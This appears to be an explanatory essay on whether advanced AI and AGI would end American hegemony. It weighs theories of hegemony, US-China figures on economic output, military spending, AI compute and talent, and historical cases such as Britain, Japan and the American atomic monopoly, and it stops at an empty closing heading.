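# Would advanced AI end American hegemony, and could any single power be a hegemon afterwards?

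## What is hegemony, and what does a hegemon gain from it?

In international relations, a hegemon is a state that is far stronger than the others and able to shape the rules they follow. Historians usually apply the term to Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. American hegemony still rests on unusual advantages. Governments around the world keep their savings in dollars, American forces can operate on every ocean, and American officials led the design of the institutions through which states trade, borrow and settle disputes. As AI systems take over more intellectual work, researchers and governments have begun to ask whether advanced AI would strengthen or end American hegemony, and whether any state could be a hegemon afterwards.

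Part of the disagreement arises because the word "hegemony" combines strength with influence over rules. In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) use "unipolarity" for strength alone. They define a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way, and that also excels in every component of power: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military might and competent organisation. A world with one such state is unipolar, whether other states follow it, resent it or work around it.

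Hegemony also differs from empire. *U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective* (Chase-Dunn and Zhai, 2025) points out that a hegemon can steer states it has never conquered. The hegemon does so through some mixture of coercion and consent.

Strength can even reduce a state's influence. When other states arm, ally or obstruct to offset a stronger one, they are "balancing" against it. The milder forms of balancing, mostly withholding cooperation, are hard to punish. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth suggest that the United States may have become both more capable and more constrained when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its allies had deferred to it partly because they feared the Soviets, and they no longer had that reason.

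The United States between the world wars is the clearest case of a leading economy that was not a hegemon. It already had the world's largest economy in 1929. Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* retells the economic historian's 1973 argument that the Great Depression was so deep because the world economy had no leader. In 1931 a crisis in Vienna, a fairly minor financial centre, spread to Berlin and then to London and New York, and no government stopped it. Kindleberger thought that some country had to keep its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, make long-term loans abroad during slumps, and supply credit in a panic. In his view, Britain had done this before 1914 but no longer had the resources, and the United States had the resources but did not see the job as its own.

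### What holds a hegemony up, and what would end it

Kindleberger's explanation grew into hegemonic stability theory, the view that an open and orderly world economy needs one dominant state to maintain it. Stability is a public good, meaning that states benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Each small state does best by leaving others to provide it, so nobody does unless one state is large enough to gain from providing it alone. On this view, a hegemony ends when the leader loses either the means or the will to do so. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky still applies that test in *What comes after America's retreat?* (2026), writing that the international rule of law depends on a leading power "able and willing" to enforce it.

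How the hegemon gets other states to cooperate is less clear. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, separates a carrot version of the theory, in which the hegemon rewards smaller states for cooperating, from a stick version, in which it threatens those that don't. He then models the stick version as a simple game in which two countries share a system of fixed exchange rates. The smaller country produces a share *s* of world output and the larger produces 1 − *s*. A country that devalues its currency takes an amount *g* of output from the other, but each devaluation also disrupts the system, causing a total loss *c* that the two countries share in proportion to their size. The smaller country therefore gains from devaluing if *g* > *sc* and the larger one doesn't retaliate, while the larger one gains from retaliating only if *g* > (1 −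 *s*)*c*.

If the two countries are the same size, their thresholds are equal. Any devaluation worth making is then also worth retaliating against, so neither country devalues. Suppose instead that the smaller country produces a tenth of world output, with *c* at 10 and *g* at 3. Its threshold is 1 and the hegemon's is 9. The small country devalues, and the hegemon tolerates it because it would lose more by retaliating than it would recover. A large state is therefore unlikely to devalue, but also unlikely to punish small states that do. Eichengreen's history is consistent with this. Negotiation among governments mattered a great deal even when Britain or the United States was dominant, and a hegemon's willingness to stabilise the system tended to erode its capacity to keep doing so.

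The political scientist Robert Keohane raised another doubt in *After Hegemony* (1984), arguing that institutions built by a hegemon could keep states cooperating after its power had gone. There is an irony here, which DeLong, in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, points out: Keohane took American decline as given at a time when the American ability to lead was rising. The survey article *Hegemony, Hierarchy, and Unipolarity* describes the whole debate of that period as resting on the same mistake. Scholars have announced the end of American hegemony before, wrongly, and that is a reason to ask for good evidence now. (DeLong does think that it has since ended, and dates the fall to the election of 2016.)

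Robert Gilpin, a political scientist at Princeton, analysed hegemony in terms of its revenue and costs. Dominance brings in revenue, but the dominant state must also pay for armies, allies, foreign aid and the upkeep of the world economy, and none of that spending makes it more productive. *Equilibrium and Decline* (Gilpin, 1981) argues that once a hegemon has stopped expanding, these costs tend to rise faster than its capacity to meet them. Meanwhile, other states grow at different rates. *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) finds the same pattern in Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. Athens grew rich on trade and sea power while Sparta, the reigning hegemon, kept to itself. The Greek states divided into two camps, a series of diplomatic crises led to war, and the war established a new ranking among them. For Gilpin, then, a hegemony ends when its surplus runs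 short and a challenger forces a confrontation, although he considers the structure of the system a necessary but not sufficient cause of such wars.

A. F. K. Organski had set out a related idea, power transition theory, in a 1958 textbook. He argued that peace is safest while the states that like the existing order are much stronger than those that don't, and that the danger of war is greatest when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the leader. Many balance-of-power thinkers expected the opposite, that peace would hold when rivals were evenly matched. In Organski's theory, a hegemony ends when another state catches up, and whether it ends in war depends a good deal on whether the newcomer wants different rules.

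Susan Strange thought that comparisons of relative strength missed structural power, which she considered more important. Structural power is the power to decide how things are done, and so to set the framework within which everyone else has to operate. Her *States and Markets* (1988), quoted in Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, names four sources of it: control over security, production, credit, and knowledge and ideas. A state with structural power seldom needs to threaten anyone, because other governments and firms adapt to the framework on their own.

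By this measure the United States of the 1980s had lost nothing. Strange (1987), in *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony*, looked to American domestic politics for the causes of disorder. A hegemony of this kind would end only if control of the four structures passed to someone else, not necessarily a state. Strange remarked that power over knowledge can easily lie partly outside any government's control. AI is an example, since private companies build the leading models.

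Consent matters most in the theory of G. John Ikenberry, also of Princeton. A state that wins a great war suddenly gains power over others, and Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, gives it three options. It can dominate the other states, withdraw, or turn its temporary advantage into an order they accept. They will accept it only if the leader calms their fears of domination and abandonment, which it does by binding itself to institutions that limit how it can use its power. Weaker states get some protection in exchange for accepting rules that the leader likes and that may outlast its lead. Such a hegemony ends when the other states stop believing in this bargain. Ikenberry's *Liberal Leviathan* calls this a crisis of authority.

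The objection to this is that a state strong enough to build the institutions is strong enough to ignore them. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts for this sort of reason that binding institutions explain as much as Ikenberry claims. George W. Bush's attempt to break free of them as president gave the objection some support. Ikenberry admits that the attempt fits badly with the strong form of his claim, that the United States had bound itself too tightly to get loose. He falls back on a weaker form, that a president can break the bonds but will suffer for it.

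These theories imply different things about what an AI boom could repair. In Gilpin's theory, faster growth would restore the hegemon's surplus, and in Organski's it would hold off the challenger. In Kindleberger's, it would give the leader the means to stabilise the world economy but would not make it more willing to do so. In Ikenberry's, the effect could go either way. A sudden jump in one state's strength gives the others more to fear and also more reason to want a binding agreement, so much depends on whether the leader offers one.

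### The privileges

Hegemonic privileges are the particular benefits that a state draws from its position. Five of them matter most in the American case.

- A reserve currency: because foreign governments and banks want to hold dollars, the United States can borrow cheaply in money that it issues itself.
- Military reach: superiority at sea, in the air and in space, which the political scientist Barry Posen calls "command of the commons", lets one state send large forces anywhere while others can fight only near home or with its help.
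- Chokepoints: a state that controls a part of a supply chain or network that many need can cut others off from it, or win concessions by threatening to.
- Rule-making: a state that leads in drafting international rules can write its own preferences into them, and everyone else then bears more of the cost of adjusting.
- Alliances: states that rely on the hegemon for protection tend to give way to it on other matters, such as trade and money.

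Each of these depends on other people's choices, though not to the same degree. Strange noted that control of credit brings purchasing power without work or trade, but ultimately depends on the borrower's reputation and the lender's confidence. Alliances give leverage only while the allies feel threatened. Ikenberry and colleagues report co-author Michael Mastanduno's argument that Washington lost some of its hold over its main economic partners once the Soviet threat was gone. Military reach needs the least consent, but it does not reliably deliver results. The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology* lists Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran as places where enormous American spending brought no strategic victory.

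A hegemon has the duties Kindleberger described as well as privileges, but it is free to neglect those duties. Mastanduno expects a dominant state to be both "system maker and privilege taker", supplying public goods while using its position to push costs onto others. There is no firm theoretical answer on how it will balance the two. A state without rivals has more capacity to provide public goods and a larger stake in the system, but less reason to care what anyone thinks of its conduct.

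### AGI, and two separate questions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task humans can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all such tasks. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and each advance speeds up the next, so the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. This is the reasoning behind the old idea, repeated in Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, that superintelligence would be the last invention people need to make.

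Definitions of AGI differ enough to matter in politics. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it loosely as AI that reaches human levels of performance on "a wide variety of tasks". A system could meet that standard well before it could do every task, so two governments could sincerely disagree about whether one of them already had AGI. CNAS divides the contest between the United States and China into four phases: both pursue AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. It warns that these phases might blur because the arrival of AGI could turn out to be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case there may be no particular day on which one country's lead begins.

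A state that had AGI would still have to put it to work on valuable tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and turn the results into wealth and influence. CNAS expects that this could sometimes fail.

Writers on AI and world politics often conflate two questions: whether AGI would change the ranking of states, and whether the top-ranked state would still have a hegemon's privileges. The answers can combine in four ways.

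| | First place still brings privileges | First place no longer brings privileges |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States stays first** | American hegemony continues | Still first, no longer hegemon |
| **The United States loses first place** | A new hegemon, most likely China | No hegemon |

Some think the United States is already in the upper right cell, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Kagan (2026), in *America vs. the World*, argues that the American order is over because Washington chose to stop sustaining it, although it still had the material strength to do so. That is a failure of will in Kindleberger's sense, and more advanced AI would not fix it. On the left, Jacobin's *A Post-Order World* (2026) attributes the breakdown to other states withdrawing their consent and sees no single power taking the United States' place. If that is right, and the United States also lost its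 lead in strength, the result would be the lower right cell.

A world without a hegemon could still have rules. In *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Maben (2026) pressed Ikenberry on how anyone could separate American hegemony from the wider liberal order. Ikenberry still distinguished American power from the world the United States has tried to create, and he thinks the order is likely to persist even if American hegemony declines.

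The table's columns are also less clear-cut than its rows, because a state can lose some privileges and keep others, and a state far from first place can hold one. Iran is not a hegemon, but it controls the Strait of Hormuz, a chokepoint that much of the world's oil trade depends on, and closed it in its conflict with the United States.

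## How strong is the American position today, and how close is China?

Any claim about how AGI would change the ranking of states needs a starting point, which depends a good deal on the measure used. In this table the American figure is 100 on every line.

| Measure | China, if the United States is 100 |
|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | 4 |
| AI computing power added since 2022, by location | 14 |
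| Military spending, 2025 | 35 |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2026 | 66 |
| Top AI researchers, by place of work, 2022 | 67 |
| GDP at purchasing power parity, 2025 | 134 |
| Manufacturing output, mid-2020s | about 165 |
| Electricity generation, 2024 | about 230 |

China trails the United States badly in capital and chips for AI, but leads by a wide margin in factories and power stations. Writers disagree about who is ahead largely because they disagree about which of these will matter more.

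### Output, industry and arms

At market exchange rates, the American economy is about 50 percent larger than China's. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October forecasts, puts 2026 output at $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China. China's economy is larger at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts China's share of world output in 2025 at 19.6 percent by this measure, and the American share at 14.6 percent. World output was about $210 trillion by the same measure, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), so these shares come to roughly $41 trillion for China and $31 trillion for the United States.

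Comparing economies at market exchange rates comes closer to measuring influence over other countries, because governments buy oil and foreign chips, and lend money abroad, at those rates. Comparing them by purchasing power comes closer to measuring what a country could produce for itself in a long war, because a government pays its own soldiers and shipbuilders at domestic prices, which are low in China.

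At market exchange rates, China's economy has shrunk relative to the American one, from about three quarters of its size in 2021 to about two thirds now, partly because the yuan weakened and Chinese prices stagnated while American prices rose. The IMF's April projections, tabulated in NewsX's *Can India Become the World’s Third Largest Economy by 2031?*, put the American economy at $39.0 trillion and the Chinese economy at $27.5 trillion in 2031. China would then be at 70 percent of the American level, higher than now but still below its 2021 position.

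China has a clear lead in industry. By World Bank figures, it accounts for nearly 30 percent of the world's manufacturing output and the United States for about 17 percent. China generated around 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, against about 4,400 in the United States. This matters for AI because data centres use so much electricity that power supply can limit how fast a country adds them.

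The United States still spends far more on its military than China does, but its lead is shrinking. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts American spending in 2025 at $954 billion, a third of the world total, and estimates Chinese spending at $336 billion. The United States spent 2.8 times as much as China, down from 3.2 times in 2024. Part of that drop occurred because SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine in 2025. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Global military spending rise continues* quotes SIPRI's Nan Tian, who expects the decline to be short-lived because Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026.

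Between 2016 and 2025, American military spending rose 11 percent after inflation, while Chinese military spending rose 62 percent. The military takes a smaller share of China's economy, an estimated 1.7 percent of GDP compared with 3.1 percent in the United States. At the American rate, China would have spent about $610 billion in 2025. SIPRI converts Chinese spending to dollars at market exchange rates, which understates what the money buys inside China.

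The United States has lost share of world military spending mostly to countries other than China. Its share fell by 4.3 percentage points in one year, while China's stayed at 12 percent. European spending rose 14 percent, and Germany's rose 24 percent. The European members of NATO together spent $559 billion, well above the Chinese figure. Whether this weakens the American position depends on whether those countries keep acting as allies.

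### Who holds the inputs to AI?

In *The AI Divide*, a widely read *Foreign Affairs* article, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) write that the United States and China together command 90 percent of global computing power and employ 70 percent of the world's top machine learning researchers. They give no source for either number. Both are roughly right, but the first is somewhat out of date, and the second combines the two countries and so obscures a large shift between them.

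The 90 percent figure probably comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large computing clusters that the research group Epoch AI helped produce. It attributes about 75 percent of the total performance in its dataset to the United States and 15 percent to China. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, a website that compiles such figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds because outsiders can see little of China's computing infrastructure.

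Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, which uses customs records and domestic production figures to track the chips themselves. By this estimate, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes.

Smuggling makes China's share of the world's AI computing power uncertain, but probably not by enough to change the comparison with the United States substantially. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. China's total would then be around 2 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, which gives China about 12 percent. If smugglers had brought in 1.6 million H100-equivalents,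 the top of Epoch AI's range, China's share would be about 17 percent.

Companies also control computing power outside their home countries. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, some of it located abroad. Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The 90 percent figure may therefore still be about right if "command" means ownership or use, but it is too high if it refers to where the machines are.

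The American lead is even larger in the chips themselves. Nvidia, an American company, designed the chips that supply over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei, its main Chinese rival, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei lags because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and because export controls confine it to older manufacturing processes. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Together, these gaps mean Huawei's output of computing power could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's unless it finds memory abroad.

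But TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. A war over Taiwan would therefore hurt American AI as well as Chinese AI, although Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor shocks as the American one.

The 70 percent figure for researchers probably comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker of MacroPolo, a former think tank that studied the Chinese economy. The tracker used data on who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers, 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. In 2019 the shares were 59 percent and 11 percent. The two countries' combined share was 70 percent in both years, so it does not show what is probably China's fastest gain in any AI input.

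China also educates many of the researchers who work in America. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. Attracting them gives America an advantage, but it depends on visas and on where people want to live, and either could change faster than a chip industry could. Patents are weaker evidence of China's strength. Chinese applicants file many on generative AI, but MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) points out that they file fewer than a tenth of their applications abroad, and that American patents receive many more citations.

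The United States is far ahead of China in private AI investment. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion into AI in China, according to *US vs China*, although the best American models scored only slightly higher than the best Chinese ones. These figures overstate the American lead in funding because they leave out state funds, which matter more in China. But American companies also lead in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

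All of these tallies count a company's assets as its country's strength, which is debatable in the American case. The federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal describes a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons in late 2025 and early 2026, in which the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. But Segal sees little doubt that the Communist Party is in charge in China. A Chinese chip or model may therefore add more to state power than an American one of equal quality, which would offset some of the American lead in quantity.

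### Is the United States still the only pole?

Scholars who look at much the same figures disagree about whether the world is still unipolar. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that it is. They say a multipolar system requires at least three states of roughly equal strength and a bipolar system requires two, and they find that the world meets neither condition. They argue that unipolarity has instead gone from total to partial, because China can now make trouble for the United States in China's own region but cannot match it worldwide. They emphasize technology and military reach because these are harder for a rising state to acquire than GDP. They report that American firms earn more than half of the world's profits in high-technology industries, while Chinese firms earn about 6 percent.

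C. Raja Mohan, an Indian scholar, takes the same side in *The Multipolar Delusion* (2026), although India's government has long called for a multipolar world.

Øystein Tunsjø, a Norwegian political scientist, reached a different answer in *The Return of Bipolarity in World Politics* (2018). He argues that the world is bipolar because China has come much closer to the United States in power and left every other state far behind, even if it is not America's equal. Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper go further in *Yes, the World Is Multipolar* (2023), arguing that a system is multipolar if more than two states have significant power, even if their power is unequal.

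Much of this dispute is therefore about the threshold for counting as a pole. Tunsjø's test can be applied to the figures, but the result depends on the measure. The world looks bipolar in GDP, since the IMF projects that China's economy in 2031 will be four times the size of India's, which would then be third. It looks unipolar in military spending, where the big drop comes after first place. China spends 35 percent of what the United States does, while Russia, in third place, spends 57 percent of what China does. Segal calls the AI world bipolar, which is true in the sense that nobody else is close, but one pole is much larger than the other in computing power.

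American hegemony could be ending even if Brooks and Wohlforth are right about unipolarity. Kagan's argument that Washington has abandoned its own order is compatible with every number in the table. The dollar's share of official reserves has also slipped for two decades, while the American share of world output has held up fairly well.

### Can past empires date the American decline?

Patel, Hansmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *American hegemony at a critical juncture, lessons from history's great powers*, try to date the decline. They studied 29 empires since 600 BC that each controlled more than 1.2 million square miles at their height, recording the greatest area of each and the years it began, was largest and ended. They then scaled every lifespan to a common length, fitted a cubic curve to the rise and fall of territory, and averaged the curves within two groups, the largest empires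 and those of the industrial age. When they apply the pattern to the United States, the turning points fall between 2032 and 2067.

They also looked for historical signs of decline in the present United States and found several, including internal division, weakened alliances and challengers with their own ideas about the rules. They still regard the country as a hegemon for now, and say they are not offering a deterministic forecast.

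The dates deserve little weight. The model measures power by land area, and American power has never depended mainly on holding land, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. Every empire in the sample has an end year, so the average curve must eventually fall, and the method could not have shown that a leading power lasts indefinitely. The curve is also a cubic with four adjustable coefficients, and three dates and one area are too little information to show that this shape is better than another.

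Even with good data, 29 cases would not support a window as narrow as the 35 years that Patel and colleagues give. If the lifespans of empires vary with a standard deviation of 200 years, which is plausible for a sample that runs from the brief Macedonian empire to the Roman one, the average lifespan is known to within about 200/√29, or 37 years. But the United States is a single new case, and a single case can easily fall 200 years to either side of the average. The number of relevant cases is also well below 29, because few of these empires operated in an industrial world economy, and perhaps only Britain led one in anything like the American way.

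The history does support the modest point that no state has stayed on top for good. That is evidence against treating American primacy as permanent, but it doesn't help predict whether that primacy will end in 2035 or 2135. The model also has no term for technology, so it would not capture any change AI made to how fast states rise and fall.

### What is China trying to do with AI?

American discussion often assumes that both countries are racing for AGI. Jacob Stokes of CNAS tests this by considering four interpretations of Chinese policy, which differ on whether and how far Beijing is pursuing AGI. He concludes that China's approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding goal for the Chinese AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be.

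The clearest official statement of what Beijing does want from AI is the "AI+" plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The plan is mostly about adoption and names six areas for AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants the penetration rate of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It wants China to be an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

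A factory or town hall can count towards the 90 percent target by installing an AI agent without becoming more productive, and Chinese officials have strong reasons to report that they met the target. Still, the plan suits China because it uses the country's abundant industry and needs less computing power, which China lacks, than a race to build the largest models would. Winter-Levy and Leicht expect the bottleneck in AI to move towards deployment, meaning the manufacturing, robotics and applied research that turn a model's abilities into something of value. They write that China has vast capacity in these areas, while American capacity is limited.

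The two countries are to some extent making different bets. The American lead in chips and capital matters most if most of the gains from AI go to whoever has the most capable model, while the bottom rows of the table matter more if the gains go to whoever puts good-enough models to work most widely. The bets overlap, since American firms also sell AI to ordinary businesses and Chinese firms also train frontier models, those among the most capable in existence. Beijing could also change course, and would have strong reason to if it saw AGI arriving elsewhere.

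### The trend before AGI

The United States is already losing ground on several measures. Its share of world military spending has fallen since 2020, and its share of top AI researchers fell by 17 percentage points in three years. China overtook it in manufacturing around 2010 and in GDP at purchasing power parity some years later. AGI caused none of this, so anyone who forecasts that AGI will end American hegemony has to show that AGI would be a cause, not just that the hegemony would end after AGI arrives.

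The effect of advanced AI should be measured against what would have happened anyway, and the IMF's projections give a rough baseline. They show China's economy growing from about 64 percent of the size of the American one in 2026 to 70 percent in 2031, at market exchange rates. (The 64 percent comes from the April forecasts; the October ones put it at 66.) If China kept gaining at that pace, it would draw level around 2050. That is a weak forecast, since extending the 2021 trend in the same way has proved wrong, but it gives a date to argue against.

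The baseline also already includes some of the effect that people expect from AGI, because investment in data centres counts towards American GDP. Some of that effect would disappear if the AI boom ended. If America still leads in 2040, the reason might be its universities, its allies or a slow Chinese economy rather than AI.

So if China caught up with the United States in the late 2040s, that alone would be poor evidence that AGI had caused American decline. If China caught up by 2033, or if the American economy had grown to twice the size of China's by then, something would have broken the trend, and AGI would be a plausible cause.

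## Did earlier technological leads make or unmake leading powers?

New technology has helped change the ranking of states before. It lifted Britain above much larger countries from the late eighteenth century, and it helped the United States pass Britain about a century later. Scholars disagree about what the winning state did better than its rivals, and their two main explanations lead to different forecasts for AI.

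The older explanation is that a state rises by dominating invention in leading sectors, new industries that grow much faster than the rest of the economy. The state earns outsized profits while others struggle to catch up. The IMF (2024) credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularising this account, in a review of a book that disputes it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's version, in which great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

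In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the state that best spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy will rise, whoever invented it. Such technologies, like electricity, keep improving for decades and are useful in most industries. In his account, the scarce resource is a large supply of ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to thousands of different workplaces, rather than a few outstanding scientists.

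The accounts also differ on timing. Gains should come early and in a few industries if leading sectors explain the rise of states, but late and in many if diffusion does. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding gave British cotton, German chemicals, and Japanese cars and consumer electronics as the usual examples of leading sectors.

### Britain, Germany and the United States

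The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain made about 2 percent of the world's manufactures in 1750 and about 23 percent in 1880. Cotton was the leading sector. Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine in 1769, and by the 1830s cotton goods made up about half of British exports.

The timing fits Ding's account better. Britain's share of world manufacturing was only 4 percent in 1800 and just under 10 percent in 1830, then doubled by 1860. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in the same year as Arkwright's machine, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention. Ding gives most of the credit to iron machinery and to the mechanics who could build and repair it across many trades. But Britain led in both cotton and the spread of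 machinery, so the British case can't show which mattered more.

The next transition better distinguishes between these accounts. William Perkin, an English chemist, made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but German companies built the industry, and by 1913 they made more than four fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. On the leading-sector account, Germany should have succeeded Britain. But between 1880 and 1913, the American share of world manufacturing rose from 15 to 32 percent, while Germany's rose from 9 to 15 and Britain's fell from 23 to 14.

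Ding's explanation is that Americans spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and trained mechanical engineers to work with them. British officials had noticed the American lead in these methods by 1854, when a government committee toured American workshops and bought machinery there for the rifle factory at Enfield.

A simpler explanation for part of this is that the United States had more people. By 1913 its population was more than twice Britain's, while by Bairoch's figures it manufactured only about 10 percent more per head. Diffusion can explain how Americans reached and slightly passed British manufacturing per head, but population accounts for most of the gap in total output. Similarly, China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it could have a much larger economy without matching American output per head.

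The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, about seventy years before the United States became hegemon. If AGI made China's economy the largest, history gives little reason to expect that China would gain a hegemon's privileges at once.

### Japan as a test

In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, for reasons that fit the leading-sector account. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and by 1988 they sold about half of the world's semiconductors. At market exchange rates, Japan's economy grew from about a third the size of the American economy in 1985 to nearly three quarters in 1995, then fell to about 14 percent by 2024.

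Those figures exaggerate both the rise and the fall, because the yen more than doubled in value against the dollar in the first ten years and later lost much of that gain. At purchasing power parity, Japan never rose much above 40 percent of the American level, but it did stop catching up. In the late 1990s, productivity growth sped up in American industries that used computers but didn't make them, such as retail and wholesale trade, and Japan had no comparable boom. Ding attributes the difference to the American lead in training software engineers and using computers across the economy.

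Japan is good evidence against the claim that leading in an important new industry is enough to make a country the leading power. It is weaker evidence for the diffusion account, because a property and stock market crash, an ageing population and a trade agreement that restrained its chip exports all hit Japan in the same period. A defender of the leading-sector account could reply that the real leading sectors were software and microprocessors, in which American companies were ahead. That reply is hard to refute, but if scholars can identify the leading sector only after they know who won, the account can't help anyone forecast. Ding's account has a milder version of this problem, since it took decades to see which technologies were general-purpose. AI is easy to classify, because hardly anyone doubts that it has uses in most industries.

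### What each account predicts for AI

If leading sectors determine which powers lead, the United States should gain soon. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House select committee on China in April 2026, said that America would hold the decisive advantage if compute and the race to AGI were all that mattered. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a total of $650 billion in 2026, an average of roughly $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year.

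If diffusion decides which power leads, those sums are a weaker guide than how many mid-sized manufacturers, hospitals and local governments use AI well, and how many people can install and adapt it. The largest gains would also come later, perhaps after the frontier companies had lost much of their lead.

Beijing's AI+ plan is mostly about adoption, but experts disagree about whether China would win a contest of that kind. Those whom Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) consulted for *AI and Geopolitics* thought China highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, but thought it might do better than the United States at building existing AI into its workflows and weapons. Ding has argued nearly the reverse, that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it. Forecasters can use the diffusion account to decide what to measure, but it doesn't by itself favour either country.

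### The bomb that only one country had

Cotton and computers changed how states ranked by changing their economies. People who expect AGI to bring sudden dominance often imagine something more like the atomic bomb. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage could drive an all-out race.

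The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city, and no other state could counter it. No other modern case comes as close to a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

American leaders got little out of their monopoly on the atomic bomb. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about it and conceded nothing. Moscow rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, tightened its control over Poland, Hungary and Romania, and backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia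 in February 1948. That June it blockaded West Berlin, and the Western allies had to fly in food and coal for almost a year. A state with a decisive advantage would not normally have to do that.

The best candidate for a success is Iran, which Soviet troops left in 1946 under American pressure. Harry Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The bomb may also have deterred Soviet moves such as an attack on the planes supplying Berlin. Threats usually work better at stopping a rival from acting than at making it give up something it already holds.

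One reason for the disappointing results was that the United States had few bombs. According to figures the government later declassified, it had 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Soviet spies had penetrated the bomb programme, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. By 1949 the United States had 170 warheads, so its arsenal was becoming large enough to decide a war just as its monopoly ended.

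American leaders were also unwilling to start a war to preserve their lead, and they misjudged how long it would last. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet atomic test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for one. Espionage had helped the Soviets copy the American design. Jacob Stokes of CNAS now recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which makes sense only if a second country could copy it.

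A lead in AGI might build on itself, which makes the American atomic monopoly that began in 1945 a very imperfect comparison. An atomic bomb can't design a better bomb, run a factory or add to GDP. The monopoly is still a warning that having a technology is not the same as having enough of it, a workable way to use it, and a government willing to do so.

### Why inventors often lose the military lead

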